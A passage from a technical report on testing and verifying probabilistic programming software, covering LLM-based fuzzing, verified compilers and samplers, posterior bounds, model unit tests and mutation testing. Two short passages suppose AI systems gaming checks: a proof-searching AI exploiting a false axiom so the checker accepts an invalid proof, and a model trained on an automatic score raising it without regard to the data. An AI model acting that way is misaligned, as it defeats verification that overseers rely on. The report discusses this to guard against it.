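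Small cases also help distinguish bugs from slow convergence. The reduced program has a textbook formula for its answer. Even without one, a developer could quickly do a long reference run, since 10,000 iterations of NUTS took 0.26 seconds on the reduced program, compared with 463 seconds on the original. Once the bug is fixed, the small program can serve as a fast regression test.

Shrinking the program only slightly reduces how much of the engine's code it executes. For the programs from Stan's bug reports, the average number of lines executed fell from 9,796 to 8,996. The developer has a much simpler model to think about but must still search almost as much code for the fault.

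Programs that trigger silent errors are also harder to shrink than programs that crash. For a crash, Storm only has to check that the same error message appears. When the failure is a wrong posterior, each simplification changes the correct answer, so the tool needs a new reference result at every step. Only 5 of the 47 failures produced unexpected values without a crash or an undefined result, and one of those was a wrong effective sample size.

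### Fuzzing with language models

Language models are a new source of oracles because they can read a function's documentation and propose properties its output should satisfy. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read the code of 100 Python packages, proposed properties the code was supposed to have, and wrote tests to search for counterexamples. It reviewed the failures before reporting them.

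One of the bugs was in the Wald distribution sampler in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python. The sampler sometimes returned negative draws, though the distribution allows only positive values. The code subtracted two nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error could exceed the true difference. NumPy's developers accepted a correction. The agent could find this bug because any negative draw is an error. If all the draws had been positive but slightly too spread out, the agent would have needed a statistical test.

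The agent produced 984 reports, at $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be real bugs. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a rubric, 18 were real.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present TransFuzz, a tool for finding silent bugs, in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*. TransFuzz uses a language model to extract three things from a past bug report: the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug, and the check that exposed it. It then looks for functions that do a similar job and adapts the test to them. TransFuzz generated about 36,000 test programs from 7,466 past PyTorch issues, at a cost of $89.

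It found 79 new bugs in three libraries. Of these, 31 were silent, all in PyTorch, and 23 of the silent bugs were more than three years old. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common check in earlier fuzzers, would have missed 30 of the silent bugs.

"Silent" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere in this report. Seven of the 31 bugs were misleading messages, and one made a function slow. Only a few produced wrong numbers, including a wrong gradient and wrong results from an addition function. At least five involved functions that set the seed or state of the random-number generator in compiled code. Such bugs could matter to Pyro, which depends on PyTorch for its gradients and random draws, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any changed a posterior.

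About 29% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were false alarms. The tool had already filtered out many others by asking a language model to question each test. One of the filtered tests was based on a multiplication bug, where a × b differed from b × a. TransFuzz had applied the same check to a function that returns the remainder after division, but the metamorphic relation is false for that function, since 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. In a false alarm that passed every filter, two ways of running a function gave different gradients. PyTorch's developers first marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided that the difference was acceptable rounding from compiler optimisations.

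Little of this work has reached probabilistic programming systems. No fuzzer specifically for them appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is about users' programs. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) helps people debug an inference run, and *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) tests programs that language models write. Jarma and colleagues know of no earlier paper on bugs in probabilistic programs or inference systems that addresses the oracle problem by turning correctness properties into automatic tests. TransFuzz's methods seem suited to Stan, Pyro and PyMC, which have years of public bug reports to learn from, but a test for a wrong posterior would still need a valid reference or relation to check it against.

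## Proving compilers, samplers and answers correct

A proof can cover every program that a compiler accepts, not just the programs and datasets that somebody has tested. Researchers usually write proofs about software in a proof assistant, which checks each logical step. The best known are Coq, Isabelle and Lean. Researchers have used these tools to verify parts of a Stan compiler and all of a compiler that produces samplers for simpler programs. A related approach computes guaranteed bounds on a single posterior.

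### What the theorem says

A proof about inference software needs three things:

- A mathematical meaning for the program. For 3 failures in 100 trials, this is the distribution whose density is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹⁷.
- A mathematical meaning for the output. For a compiler, this is the distribution that the generated code defines. For a sampler, it is the share of draws that land in each region in the long run.
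- A theorem that the two agree for every program in the language.

The proof assistant checks the theorem, but it can't check that the definitions match what users have in mind. If an author pastes the likelihood line into the failure-rate program twice, a correct compiler preserves the mistake.

*A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2015) describes an early example, a compiler verified in Isabelle. It takes a short program that generates random values, written in a small language without lists or recursion, and produces a formula. The theorem guarantees that this formula is a probability density for the program's result. For convenience, the definitions give numbers unlimited precision and set division by zero to 0 so that every operation has a result. On a real computer, dividing 1 by 0 normally gives infinity.

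### A proved compiler for part of Stan

*Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (Tassarotti and Tristan, 2023) presents ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan. It translates a Stan program into C and passes the result to CompCert, a C compiler that has its own machine-checked proof. The subset includes loops, branches, arrays and parameters with a lower limit, an upper limit or both, which is enough for the failure-rate program and ordinary regressions.

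A Stan program describes how to compute a log density, which the software keeps as a running total called the target. Tassarotti and Tristan proved three of the compiler's steps correct in Coq:

1. Replace each tilde statement with an explicit addition to the target.
2. Replace each limited parameter with one that can take any real value, and add the Jacobian.
3. Remove constants that don't affect the posterior.

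A conventional compiler must produce code that returns the same output as the source program for the same input. In the second and third steps, the new code takes different inputs or returns different numbers, and only the resulting distribution has to stay the same. Each proof therefore first shows that the compiled code returns the original log density plus a known adjustment, then compares integrals to show that this adjustment leaves the distribution unchanged.

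### Why a change of scale needs a correction

Suppose a model has a positive scale parameter σ whose density p(σ) is proportional to σ²e^(−σ). This is a gamma distribution with mean 3. The compiler replaces σ with u = log σ, which can take any real value, and recovers σ as e^u.

Equal steps in u cover unequal stretches of σ. As u goes from 0 to 0.1, σ goes from 1 to 1.105, a stretch of 0.105. As u goes from 2 to 2.1, σ goes from 7.39 to 8.17, a stretch of 0.78. The probability of a short stretch is its width times the density, and the width is about e^u times the step in u. The density of u is therefore

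q(u) = p(e^u) × e^u

The factor e^u is the Jacobian. On the log scale it becomes a simple addition:

log q(u) = log p(e^u) + u

The compiler only has to add u to the target. In the talk *Formally Verified Compilation of Probabilistic Programs*, Tassarotti handles any lower limit b the same way, by setting the parameter to e^u + b and adding u to the target.

If the compiler omitted this term, the sampler would draw u from a density proportional to p(e^u). The density of σ would then be proportional to p(σ)/σ, which here is σe^(−σ), a gamma distribution with mean 2. The 90% interval would move from 0.82–6.30 to 0.36–4.74, and all the chains would converge to the same wrong distribution. If p(σ) were e^(−σ) instead, the density without the correction would not have a finite integral, and the chains would drift towards σ = 0.

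Tassarotti and Tristan prove this step by applying the change-of-variables theorem from calculus to one parameter at a time. The proof rules out a missing or wrong Jacobian in every program the compiler accepts, including combinations of parameters that no tester has tried. It doesn't cover constraints that involve several parameters at once. For example, ProbCompCert doesn't support an increasing list of numbers that add up to 1, the type for which simulation-based calibration exposed the off-by-one Jacobian. Tassarotti and Tristan say that supporting such constraints would require substantial further proofs in multivariate calculus or linear algebra.

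### An error in the Stan manual

The third step relies on the fact that a sampler uses only ratios of densities. The normal density contains the factor 1/√(2π), about 0.4, which cancels in any ratio, so leaving it out saves computation. Stan leaves it out when the user writes a tilde statement and keeps it when the user adds the full log density to the target by hand. According to the reference manual for version 2.31, both forms give the same sampling behaviour.

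While proving this step, Tassarotti and Tristan found that the manual was wrong. The two forms can differ if a parameter's value determines how many times the program drops the constant. For example, suppose θ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and the only observation is 0. If θ is above 0.5, the program uses a tilde statement to give the observation a standard normal distribution. Otherwise, it adds the full log density of the same distribution by hand. The observation has the same distribution either way, so it gives no information about θ, and the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 should stay at 50%. But Stan drops the factor of 0.4 only in the first case, which makes values above 0.5 look 2.5 times as likely as values below it and raises the probability to 71%.

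Stan's developers confirmed that such counterexamples exist and discussed rewording the manual. Few ordinary models branch on a parameter in this way, and Stan has an optional warning that would flag many that do. ProbCompCert avoids the problem by removing constants only where it is safe. It leaves branches unchanged and changes a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed.

### What the proof leaves out

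The three proved steps are 530 lines of compiler code and required 5,760 lines of proof and specification. The formal definition of the language and a library of mathematical results added about 4,000 more. On four of five small benchmarks, the generated code took less than 85% of the time that Stan's own density code took in the same sampler. Tassarotti and Tristan caution that Stan's code spends time looking for optimisations that help only in larger models.

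Most of the system remains unproved, including the parser, the other compilation steps and the sampler. The sampler is a simple random walk, much less efficient than NUTS. The proof also doesn't yet connect formally to CompCert's, though Tassarotti and Tristan expect that it could.

The ProbCompCert paper cites the biased sampler in Stan 2.10 to 2.13 as a reason for verification and says that its approach would catch such faults. However, that fault was in the NUTS sampler, and ProbCompCert's proofs cover only the code that computes the density. To prevent a repeat, the proofs would have to cover the sampler too, which the paper leaves for future work.

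The proof also treats computer arithmetic as exact. Computers usually store real numbers in 64-bit floating point, which rounds them to about 16 significant digits. Tassarotti and Tristan added axioms to Coq which state that real numbers convert to floating point and back without loss. These axioms are false, as they acknowledge, because the format has at most 2⁶⁴ values and some different real numbers must share one. They argue that the steps preserve a program's meaning only if arithmetic is exact, so any proof that they do needs an assumption of this kind.

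The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, σ = e^u is always positive, but in 64-bit floating point, e^(−750) is too small to represent and becomes 0. Stan can therefore return a variance of exactly 0 for a parameter that should be positive, and the proof permits this. Tassarotti's talk lists three ways to handle this gap: leave it, prove limits on the rounding error, or compile to code that uses exact arithmetic.

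### Samplers built from coin flips

In *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning*, Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (2022) prove every step from program to sampler correct. Their compiler, Zar, accepts programs with discrete random choices and rational probabilities, such as 2/3. Loops can run for any number of rounds as long as they stop with probability 1. Zar turns every random choice into flips of a fair coin.

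To return "yes" with probability 2/3, the sampler flips a fair coin and returns yes if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the sampler flips again, returning no on tails and starting over on heads. The probabilities of returning yes in the first, second and third rounds are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32, and the full series adds up to 2/3. The sampler needs two flips on average.

The same method works for any fraction. For a failure rate of 3/100, the sampler needs seven coin flips, because six give only 64 outcomes and seven give 128. It assigns 3 outcomes to failure and 97 to success, and starts over on the other 28. Restarting doesn't favour either result, so the probability of failure is 3/(3 + 97), or 3/100.

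A common shortcut for choosing a random number from 0 to 199 is to take a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and keep the remainder after dividing by 200. The numbers from 0 to 55 then come up twice as often as the rest. Bagnall and colleagues point out that this "modulo bias" has broken cryptographic guarantees. They offer a Python package with samplers proved correct for such choices. Their compiled sampler took 105 milliseconds to roll a 200-sided die 100,000 times, compared with 6 milliseconds for an unproved C sampler.

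Zar conditions on data by running the model from the beginning and discarding any run that doesn't match the observations. Its draws are independent, so there is no chain that might fail to converge, but the method can be very slow. Suppose the failure rate is equally likely to be any whole percentage, and the data are 3 failures in 100 trials. About one run in 100 matches. If the program specifies which three trials failed, only about one in 16 million matches, although the posterior is the same. Bagnall and colleagues plan to compile to MCMC samplers instead.

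Their main theorem is about equidistribution. For any property of the result, such as "the failure rate is above 7%", the share of draws with that property converges to its posterior probability as the number of draws grows. The theorem assumes that the program doesn't condition on something impossible and that the coin flips are uniformly random.

A pseudorandom generator can't satisfy the assumption about coin flips exactly, because it has finite memory and must eventually repeat itself. Bagnall and colleagues say their samplers depend on OCaml's generator, the Coq checker, the OCaml compiler and a short piece of driver code. A fault in any of these could bias the draws without contradicting the theorem.

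The theorem also doesn't establish how accurate a finite run is. Zar's draws are independent, so ordinary statistics can estimate the error. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. MCMC has no such simple formula. A theorem that NUTS converges to the posterior would rule out a biased selection rule like the one in Stan 2.10. But it would also hold for a chain that needed a billion steps to leave its starting region, so an analyst would still need convergence diagnostics.

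Zar is too limited for most applied models, which have continuous parameters. The Zar paper suggests using it as a reference for testing instead. ProbFuzz, for example, could compare other systems with Zar on small discrete programs.

### Strict limits on a posterior

Another approach checks the inference engine's answer instead of proving the engine correct. For a given program and question, a separate tool computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the correct probability. If the engine's answer falls clearly outside these bounds, either the engine is wrong or it hasn't converged.

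The idea resembles the way schoolbooks introduce integrals. Suppose an AI system passes two trials without a failure, the prior on its failure rate θ is uniform, and the question is how probable it is that θ is below 0.5. The likelihood is (1 − θ)². Split the range from 0 to 1 into four equal cells and find the lowest and highest likelihood in each:

| Cell | Lowest likelihood | Highest likelihood |
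|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The lower limit uses the lowest values below 0.5 and the highest values above it, which gives 0.8125/(0.8125 + 0.3125), or 72%. Reversing the choice gives an upper limit of 96%. With 100 cells, the limits tighten to 87.0% and 88.0%, compared with the exact answer of 87.5%.

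Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) developed this idea for general programs in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*. Their tool, GuBPI, follows each path through a program and splits the range of every random draw into intervals. For each combination of intervals, it computes the range of possible results and weights. If a program could recurse indefinitely, the tool stops at a set depth and uses a cruder range for everything beyond it. Beutner and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds always enclose the posterior and that, under mild conditions, finer intervals can make them as tight as desired.

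GuBPI's main example is a lost pedestrian who starts somewhere within 3 km of home and takes random steps of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching it. A step counter measures the total distance walked as about 1.1 km, with an error of 0.1 km. The task is to infer where the walk began. Anglican, using a simple method that weights random runs by how well they fit the data, and Pyro, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave clearly different answers. Pyro's answer was wrong because it fell outside the bounds GuBPI computed, while Anglican's lay inside them.

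Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) explain the cause in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*. Pyro's algorithm seems to make an undocumented assumption that every run of the program makes the same number of random draws, which isn't true when the walk can have any number of steps.

Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI's running time with that of simulation-based calibration (SBC) on three models for which Pyro's results were wrong:

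| Model | GuBPI | SBC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-cluster model, one dimension | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
| Two-cluster model, two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Lost pedestrian | 1.5 hours | more than 300 hours |

On the pedestrian example, a shortened run of simulation-based calibration (SBC) took 32 hours and was inconclusive because the draws were strongly correlated. But GuBPI became about 370 times slower when going from one dimension to two. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, as it does with a grid. Beutner and colleagues therefore recommend GuBPI mainly for testing inference algorithms on small programs.

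The limits also vary in tightness. GuBPI bounded one probability between 0.6134 and 0.6135 in under a second, but took 27 seconds to bound another between 0.87 and 0.97. An older tool also computes strict limits, and on some queries the two tools gave contradictory results. In one case GuBPI's limits were 0.0003 and 0.0004, while the older tool's were 0.55 and 0.56. A simulation with a million samples matched GuBPI's result. A proof that a method gives valid limits doesn't guarantee that the code implementing it is correct, so these tools need testing too.

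### Loops that can run forever

Zaiser and colleagues get much faster results by allowing only discrete programs. One of their examples is the puzzle of how many rolls it takes, on average, to get a 6 with a die, given that every roll is even. The answer is 1.5, because a longer series of rolls is more likely to include an odd number, which rules it out. Many people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. In a survey on a mathematics blog, only 27% of participants chose the right answer. The puzzle can be written precisely as a short program, so a tool can check the intuition.

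The simplest way to bound the answer is to follow the loop for a few rounds and track the share of runs still unfinished. After three rolls, 24.1% of all runs have reached a 6 with only even numbers, 3.7% are still going, and the rest have produced an odd number. Runs that reached a 6 on the first roll make up 16.7% of all runs. If the unfinished runs are all counted as reaching a 6 after more than one roll, the probability of a single roll is 16.7/(24.1 + 3.7), or 60%. If they are all counted as single rolls, it is 73%. After ten rolls, the bounds are 66.66% and 66.67%, and the true value is two-thirds.

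This doesn't bound the average number of rolls, because even a tiny share of unfinished runs could last for millions of rolls. The paper's second method searches for a curve that shrinks by a constant factor with each extra roll and always stays above the true probabilities. If such a curve exists, it bounds averages too. The paper's tool, Diabolo, took 0.15 seconds to show that the average for the die is between 1.499 and 1.501.

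Diabolo found such a curve for 37 of 43 benchmark programs, in at most three seconds each. No such curve exists for five of the others, and one timed out. Some of the resulting limits were too wide to be useful. For a three-dimensional random walk, the limits on the average were 9.4 and 685,000, and computing them took nearly five minutes.

Diabolo also avoids the floating-point gap in ProbCompCert. It searches for the curve with an ordinary numerical solver, whose rounding errors sometimes produce one that slightly violates the constraints. It then checks the candidate with exact fractions, so solver errors can't produce a false limit. The tradeoff is a narrow language, with no continuous distributions, negative numbers or direct multiplication of variables.

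### Types for inference code

Type systems guarantee less but can check a program every time it compiles. A conventional type system stops a program from adding a number to text. In probabilistic programming, a type can record which random quantities a piece of code describes and what values they can take.

Variational inference needs to be checked because its objective can be ill-defined. It usually measures how close an approximation is to the posterior by drawing values from the approximation and averaging the log of the ratio of the approximation's density to the posterior's. If the approximation gives any probability to values that the posterior rules out, this average is infinite and can't be minimised. A normal approximation to a failure rate has this problem because it gives some probability to rates below 0.

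The problem can go unnoticed. After 20 failures in 100 trials, a normal approximation would have a mean of about 20% and a standard deviation of about 4%. Only about one draw in 3.5 million would fall below 0, so an optimiser would probably finish without drawing one. With 3 failures, about 2% of draws would be negative and the problem would soon become apparent.

In Pyro, the user writes the model and the approximation, called the guide, as separate programs. Bagnall and colleagues describe a 2021 type system by Wang and colleagues that guarantees the two are compatible before translating them into Pyro. Pyro's own translation and inference have not been proved correct. A compatible guide can also be inaccurate. For example, if it treats two strongly correlated unknowns as independent, it can give intervals that are far too narrow.

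*Verifying Handcoded Probabilistic Inference Procedures* (Atkinson, Yang and Carbin, 2018) applies types to handwritten inference algorithms. In its language, Shuffle, each piece of code has a type such as "density of alarm given burglary". The type checker allows only combinations that follow the rules of probability. For example, multiplying the density of A given B and C by the density of B given C produces the density of A and B given C. If a programmer assumes that two quantities are independent, Shuffle doesn't check the assumption but logs it for the programmer to review.

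The paper's own example, a textbook problem about a house alarm that a burglary or an earthquake can trigger, contains an error that types can't catch. The introduction gives a burglary a prior probability of 0.1% and an earthquake 0.2%, but the program printed later swaps these numbers. Both versions have the correct types, but with the paper's other numbers, the probability of a burglary given that the alarm has gone off is 37% in the first and 59% in the second.

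### Proofs written by AI

The work of writing proofs has been a major obstacle. ProbCompCert needed about eleven lines of proof for each line of verified compiler code, not counting the supporting mathematics. AI systems can now produce proofs on a far larger scale. *PaperFormalizer*, a tool from October 2026, translates research papers into Lean and tries to prove their results. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that the Lean version of one paper came to about 26,000 lines and also used about 2,500 lines from a separate toolkit, including results on conditional probability. For a paper on neural causal models, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired.

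Some of this work is closely related to inference software. Coretto's *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) provides five Lean formalizations of statistical theory, including the consistency and asymptotic normality of estimators. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) is about automating proofs of software. But no AI-written proof of a probabilistic compiler, a sampler or an inference engine appears to have come out by early December 2026. ProbCompCert's unproved parts would be a natural starting point, since the language it compiles already has a formal definition.

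As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the definitions and assumptions. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites one from November 2026 that is 17 million lines long. A reliable checker can verify a proof too long for anyone to read, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. *PaperFormalizer* shows each assumption in Lean next to the matching sentence in the paper, so that an author can compare them without reading the proof. For a sampler, a reviewer would have to make the same comparison for the definition of the posterior, the model of the random-number generator and the meaning of convergence.

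The reviewer would also have to look for false axioms, because a proof assistant will accept a proof of any statement once a contradiction can be derived. ProbCompCert's floating-point axioms contradict the fact that only finitely many floating-point numbers exist. Tassarotti and Tristan kept these axioms in a separate module and thought it unlikely that anyone would exploit the contradiction by accident. That assumption is reasonable for a person writing a proof by hand, but an AI system that tries thousands of routes to a finished proof could find the contradiction and use it, and the checker would accept the result. Coretto's code includes a file for auditing the axioms behind each theorem, and a proof about inference software would need the same audit.

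## Automated tests for a model's code

Analysts usually write the model themselves, and even a compiler proved correct and a perfect sampler would reproduce any mistake in it. Programmers look for mistakes in new code with unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and check the result. For a probabilistic program, these tests can skip inference. *PyMC Testing*, a skills.sh guide for PyMC users, describes a mode that replaces MCMC with draws from the prior and takes seconds instead of minutes. Such tests can show that the model builds and that the plotting code works, but they would not catch a likelihood line pasted twice into the failure-rate program.

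A test could catch that mistake only by checking the posterior, which raises the oracle problem again. But an analyst who can't state the right answer can often state a property it should have. For example, the posterior for a failure rate should differ from the prior after the program processes data from 100 trials. Statistics textbooks contain plenty of advice like this, but it is meant for people, who compare two plots or decide that an estimate is close enough.

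Jarma and colleagues turned the advice in Richard McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking* into 17 properties that a program can test. Three of them read the whole book, recorded every check it recommends, and dropped those that depend on subjective judgment. They then wrote a pass rule for each property and tried the rules on 59 PyMC models: 29 from the book, 4 from PyMC's documentation and 26 from posteriordb. Some properties apply to almost any model, and others only to a class such as models of counts. Matching properties to suitable models gave 123 tests, 72 on models that satisfy the property and 51 on models that violate it. The researchers made a faulty model themselves when the sources had none for a property.

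### Four properties and their pass rules

In parameter reconstruction, the tester chooses parameter values, simulates data from them, and fits the model to that data. The model passes if every parameter's posterior interval contains the chosen value. This is one round of the procedure that simulation-based calibration repeats hundreds of times, so it reliably finds only gross errors. With 90% intervals and values drawn from the prior, a correct program with one parameter fails one round in ten, while the program with the pasted line fails about one in four.

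The information content of the likelihood is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is zero when the two are identical. A result close to zero fails because it means the data barely changed the prior, perhaps because the model's author connected them to the wrong part of the program. For 3 failures in 100 trials and a uniform prior, the divergence is 2.6. It would be 0 if the program never used the data, so this check catches a fault that simulation-based calibration misses when it ranks only the parameters. But the pasted line raises the divergence to 3.0, so a program that overstates its evidence scores better than the correct one.

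Another test checks how the prior behaves on the outcome scale in models that use a link function to convert an unbounded parameter into a probability or a count. The tester draws parameters from the prior, converts them, and sorts the results into buckets of equal width. The model passes if every bucket holds at least a minimum share of the draws.

The over-dispersion test applies to models of counts. A model fails if the variance estimated from the fitted model is larger than the variance that the likelihood implies. In a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts, the variance equals the mean. Suppose again that all 3 failures in 100 trials came from one of ten tasks. The counts per task are one 3 and nine 0s, with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.9, three times the variance of a Poisson distribution with that mean. The usual remedy is a negative binomial distribution, which has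 a separate parameter for the extra variance. Unlike a test on simulated data, this one can reveal a false assumption about the real data. Ten counts from a true Poisson distribution often have a variance above their mean, so a tester who compares the variance and mean of raw counts has to allow for chance.

### Fisher's dilution model

Jarma and colleagues' opening example, the program that estimates the concentration of organisms in a liquid, uses a model that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1922. Let ρ be the average number of organisms in one small sample. The experimenter incubates four samples and records how many show growth. If the liquid is well mixed, the number of organisms in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, so a sample is sterile with probability e^(−ρ). In a rich liquid all four samples grow, which shows only that ρ is large. The experimenter therefore dilutes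 the liquid to half its concentration, tests four more samples, and repeats. After k dilutions, the probability of growth is

π_k = 1 − e^(−ρ/2^k)

Rearranging this gives a straight line in k, which is the form the program uses:

log(−log(1 − π_k)) = log ρ − k log 2

An analyst who knows nothing about the concentration might give log ρ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. For the undiluted liquid, this seemingly vague prior puts 41% of the probability on a growth rate below 0.1 and 47% on one above 0.9. With ten buckets, the middle eight have only 12% between them, and the lowest of these has 1.1%. The model would fail a rule that required at least 5% in each bucket. The small bug in Jarma and colleagues' own program is of this kind.

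The fault hardly matters when the experiment includes enough dilutions. But if the experimenter tests only four undiluted samples and all four show growth, the data set no upper limit on ρ, and any limit has to come from the prior. With the vague prior, the 95th percentile of the posterior is about 400 million organisms per sample. With an exponential prior on ρ with mean 1, which makes every probability of growth in an undiluted sample equally likely, it would be 4.6.

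The exponential prior passes the test, but it isn't clearly better. It gives only a 1% probability to more than 4.6 organisms per sample, and an experimenter that sure of a low concentration would have little need to dilute the liquid. Its predictions also can't be flat at every dilution step. After three dilutions, it gives a 0.4% probability that more than half the samples would grow. When a model fails this test, the analyst should recheck the prior but may decide to keep it. The test can also pass a bad prior, since it would miss a distribution that is very uneven within each bucket, as Jarma and colleagues note.

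Vague priors also affect comparisons. *God Spiked the Integers*, an online reworking of a chapter of McElreath's book, models an experiment in which chimpanzees choose between two levers. If each treatment's effect on the log-odds has a prior with standard deviation 10, the prior implies that two treatments differ by 48 percentage points on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference is about 10 points.

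### Tests that change their verdict

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. Tests of probabilistic models are prone to this because the draws change with every random seed. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020), Dutta, Shi and colleagues examined 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests, mostly from deep-learning projects, and found that randomness in the algorithm was the cause in 45. Developers most often responded by adjusting the test's threshold.

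A looser threshold also lets more faults through. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) describes a sampler test whose target has two equal, widely separated peaks. The test measured the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and failed the sampler if the gap reached 0.1. It failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code. The paper's tool raised the threshold to 0.2, which the code should stay below 99.9% of the time, and the developers accepted the change. But a sampler that puts 65% of its draws in one peak has a gap of about 0.15, so it would usually fail under the old threshold and often pass under the new one. Fixing the random seed would also have stopped the false alarms, but a harmless change to the code could then make the test fail.

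To find out whether a test is flaky, a developer has to run it repeatedly. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, work out how many runs are enough from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. A test has only two kinds of result. If one of them has probability p, the chance that k runs have not produced both is

(1 − p)^k + p^k

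The tester chooses the smallest p that matters and an acceptable chance of missing it. For p = 1% and a 2% chance of a miss, the tester needs 390 runs.

Christensen and colleagues used the same formula to test an AI agent trained to cross a slippery grid. At most one attempt in 1,000 was allowed to exceed 100 steps. The agent exceeded that limit about twice in 1,000 attempts, and a test of up to 2,995 attempts caught it 99 times out of 100. But the test fails an agent the first time it exceeds the limit, so an agent that did so once in 2,000 attempts would meet the requirement and still fail 78% of the time. This weakness doesn't matter when looking for flaky tests, because a single change of verdict is enough to show that a test is flaky.

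Jarma and colleagues ran each of their 123 tests 200 times. In theory, 14 of the 17 properties can give flaky tests, but only 6 tests passed on some runs and failed on others. By the formula above, 200 runs have a 99.8% chance of exposing a test that gives its rarer result 3% of the time. Jarma and colleagues state 99.9%, which would take 227 runs. If a test gives its rarer result once in 1,000 runs, the chance is only 18%, so it would probably go unnoticed.

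All six flaky tests were on complex models from posteriordb. Three measured information content, two checked whether the posterior has a single peak, and one checked whether it is symmetric. Tests of the same properties gave consistent results on most other models, so Jarma and colleagues conclude that flakiness depends more on the model than on the property. They used PyMC's default settings, with 1,000 draws from each of four chains, which may be too few for these models. One of the five models with flaky tests was the usual version of "eight schools", whose funnel-shaped posterior is hard to sample. Inconsistent results on that model may be a useful sign that the chains haven't explored the posterior. The overall flakiness rate of 5% may also underestimate the rate in applied work, because more than half of the 59 models came from a textbook or from documentation.

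### Planting faults in a model

A stable test can still miss faults. Jarma and colleagues found at least one model that passes and one that fails for each property, but for some properties they had only one of each. These examples show that the tests can work but don't establish how often they do.

Software engineers often evaluate a test suite with mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and counts how many of these mutants the tests detect. Jarma and colleagues believe they were the first to try this on probabilistic models. They used Cosmic Ray, a Python tool with 161 kinds of change, such as replacing a multiplication with a subtraction. It produced 3,797 mutants of their models. They did 4,273 test runs on the mutants, using only the 68 tests that had passed consistently on the original models.

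Most runs crashed before the test had checked anything. For 141 of the 161 kinds of change, more than 70% of runs ended in an error. When a mutant passed its test, the researchers compared its distributions with the original's, or checked by hand if the property didn't involve inference. None of these changes had a significant effect on the distributions. Most detections came from a single property that checks the length of a list of parameters, and most other properties detected few mutants or none. Changing a number in the code led to 133 detections, by far the most of any kind of change, but it also accounted for 1,526 of the mutants.

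A mutation score based on these results would be misleading. If crashes count as detections, a test that only runs the model would score almost as well as all 17 properties together. If they don't count, most of the remaining mutants have the same distributions as the original, so even a perfect test should let them pass. Neither score would show whether the tests can detect a plausible but wrong posterior. Other mutation tools might do better, but Cosmic Ray's changes are typical.

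A better approach is to design faults that break a particular property. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) does this for ordinary software, calling such faults property mutants and scoring each test by the share it detects. In a probabilistic model, a useful mutant would change a distribution but leave the program running. Jarma and colleagues suggest including changes to parameter values, and a wrong standard deviation in a prior would be one example. The table shows how some invented faults in the failure-rate program would affect the four properties.

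| Planted fault | One round of parameter reconstruction (90% interval) | Other three properties |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes 90% of the time | All pass |
| The program never uses the data | Passes 90% of the time | Information content fails, at 0 instead of 2.6 |
| The likelihood line appears twice | Passes about 75% of the time | All pass |
| The log-odds have a prior with standard deviation 10 | Passes about 90% of the time | Prior behaviour on the outcome scale fails |
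| One failure rate covers ten tasks of unequal difficulty | Passes 90% of the time | Over-dispersion fails |

No single run of these tests reliably detects the pasted line. Repeating parameter reconstruction on about 40 simulated datasets, which amounts to a small run of simulation-based calibration, would distinguish a 75% pass rate from a 90% pass rate at three standard errors.

Before using a mutant to score a test suite, the tester should compare long runs of the mutant and the original to check that the mutation changes the results appreciably. For instance, doubling a prior's standard deviation may hardly change the posterior when there is plenty of data, so a test of the posterior should not be marked down for missing that mutation.

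## Checking probabilistic programs written by language models

A language model can write hundreds of probabilistic programs in the time an expert needs to read one carefully, and some users can't read the programs at all. *AutoStan* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrites a Stan model to improve its predictions on held-out data. A user who doesn't read Stan fluently can ask the agent to describe the model's assumptions in words. In *RefineStat* (2025), a small language model writes the program, and the system generates new versions of the prior and likelihood to improve the diagnostics.

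In both systems, an automatic score replaces part of the checking that an expert reader used to do. The score may not detect the mistakes that language models make, and a language model trained to maximise the score may find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with the data.

### A verdict from several checks

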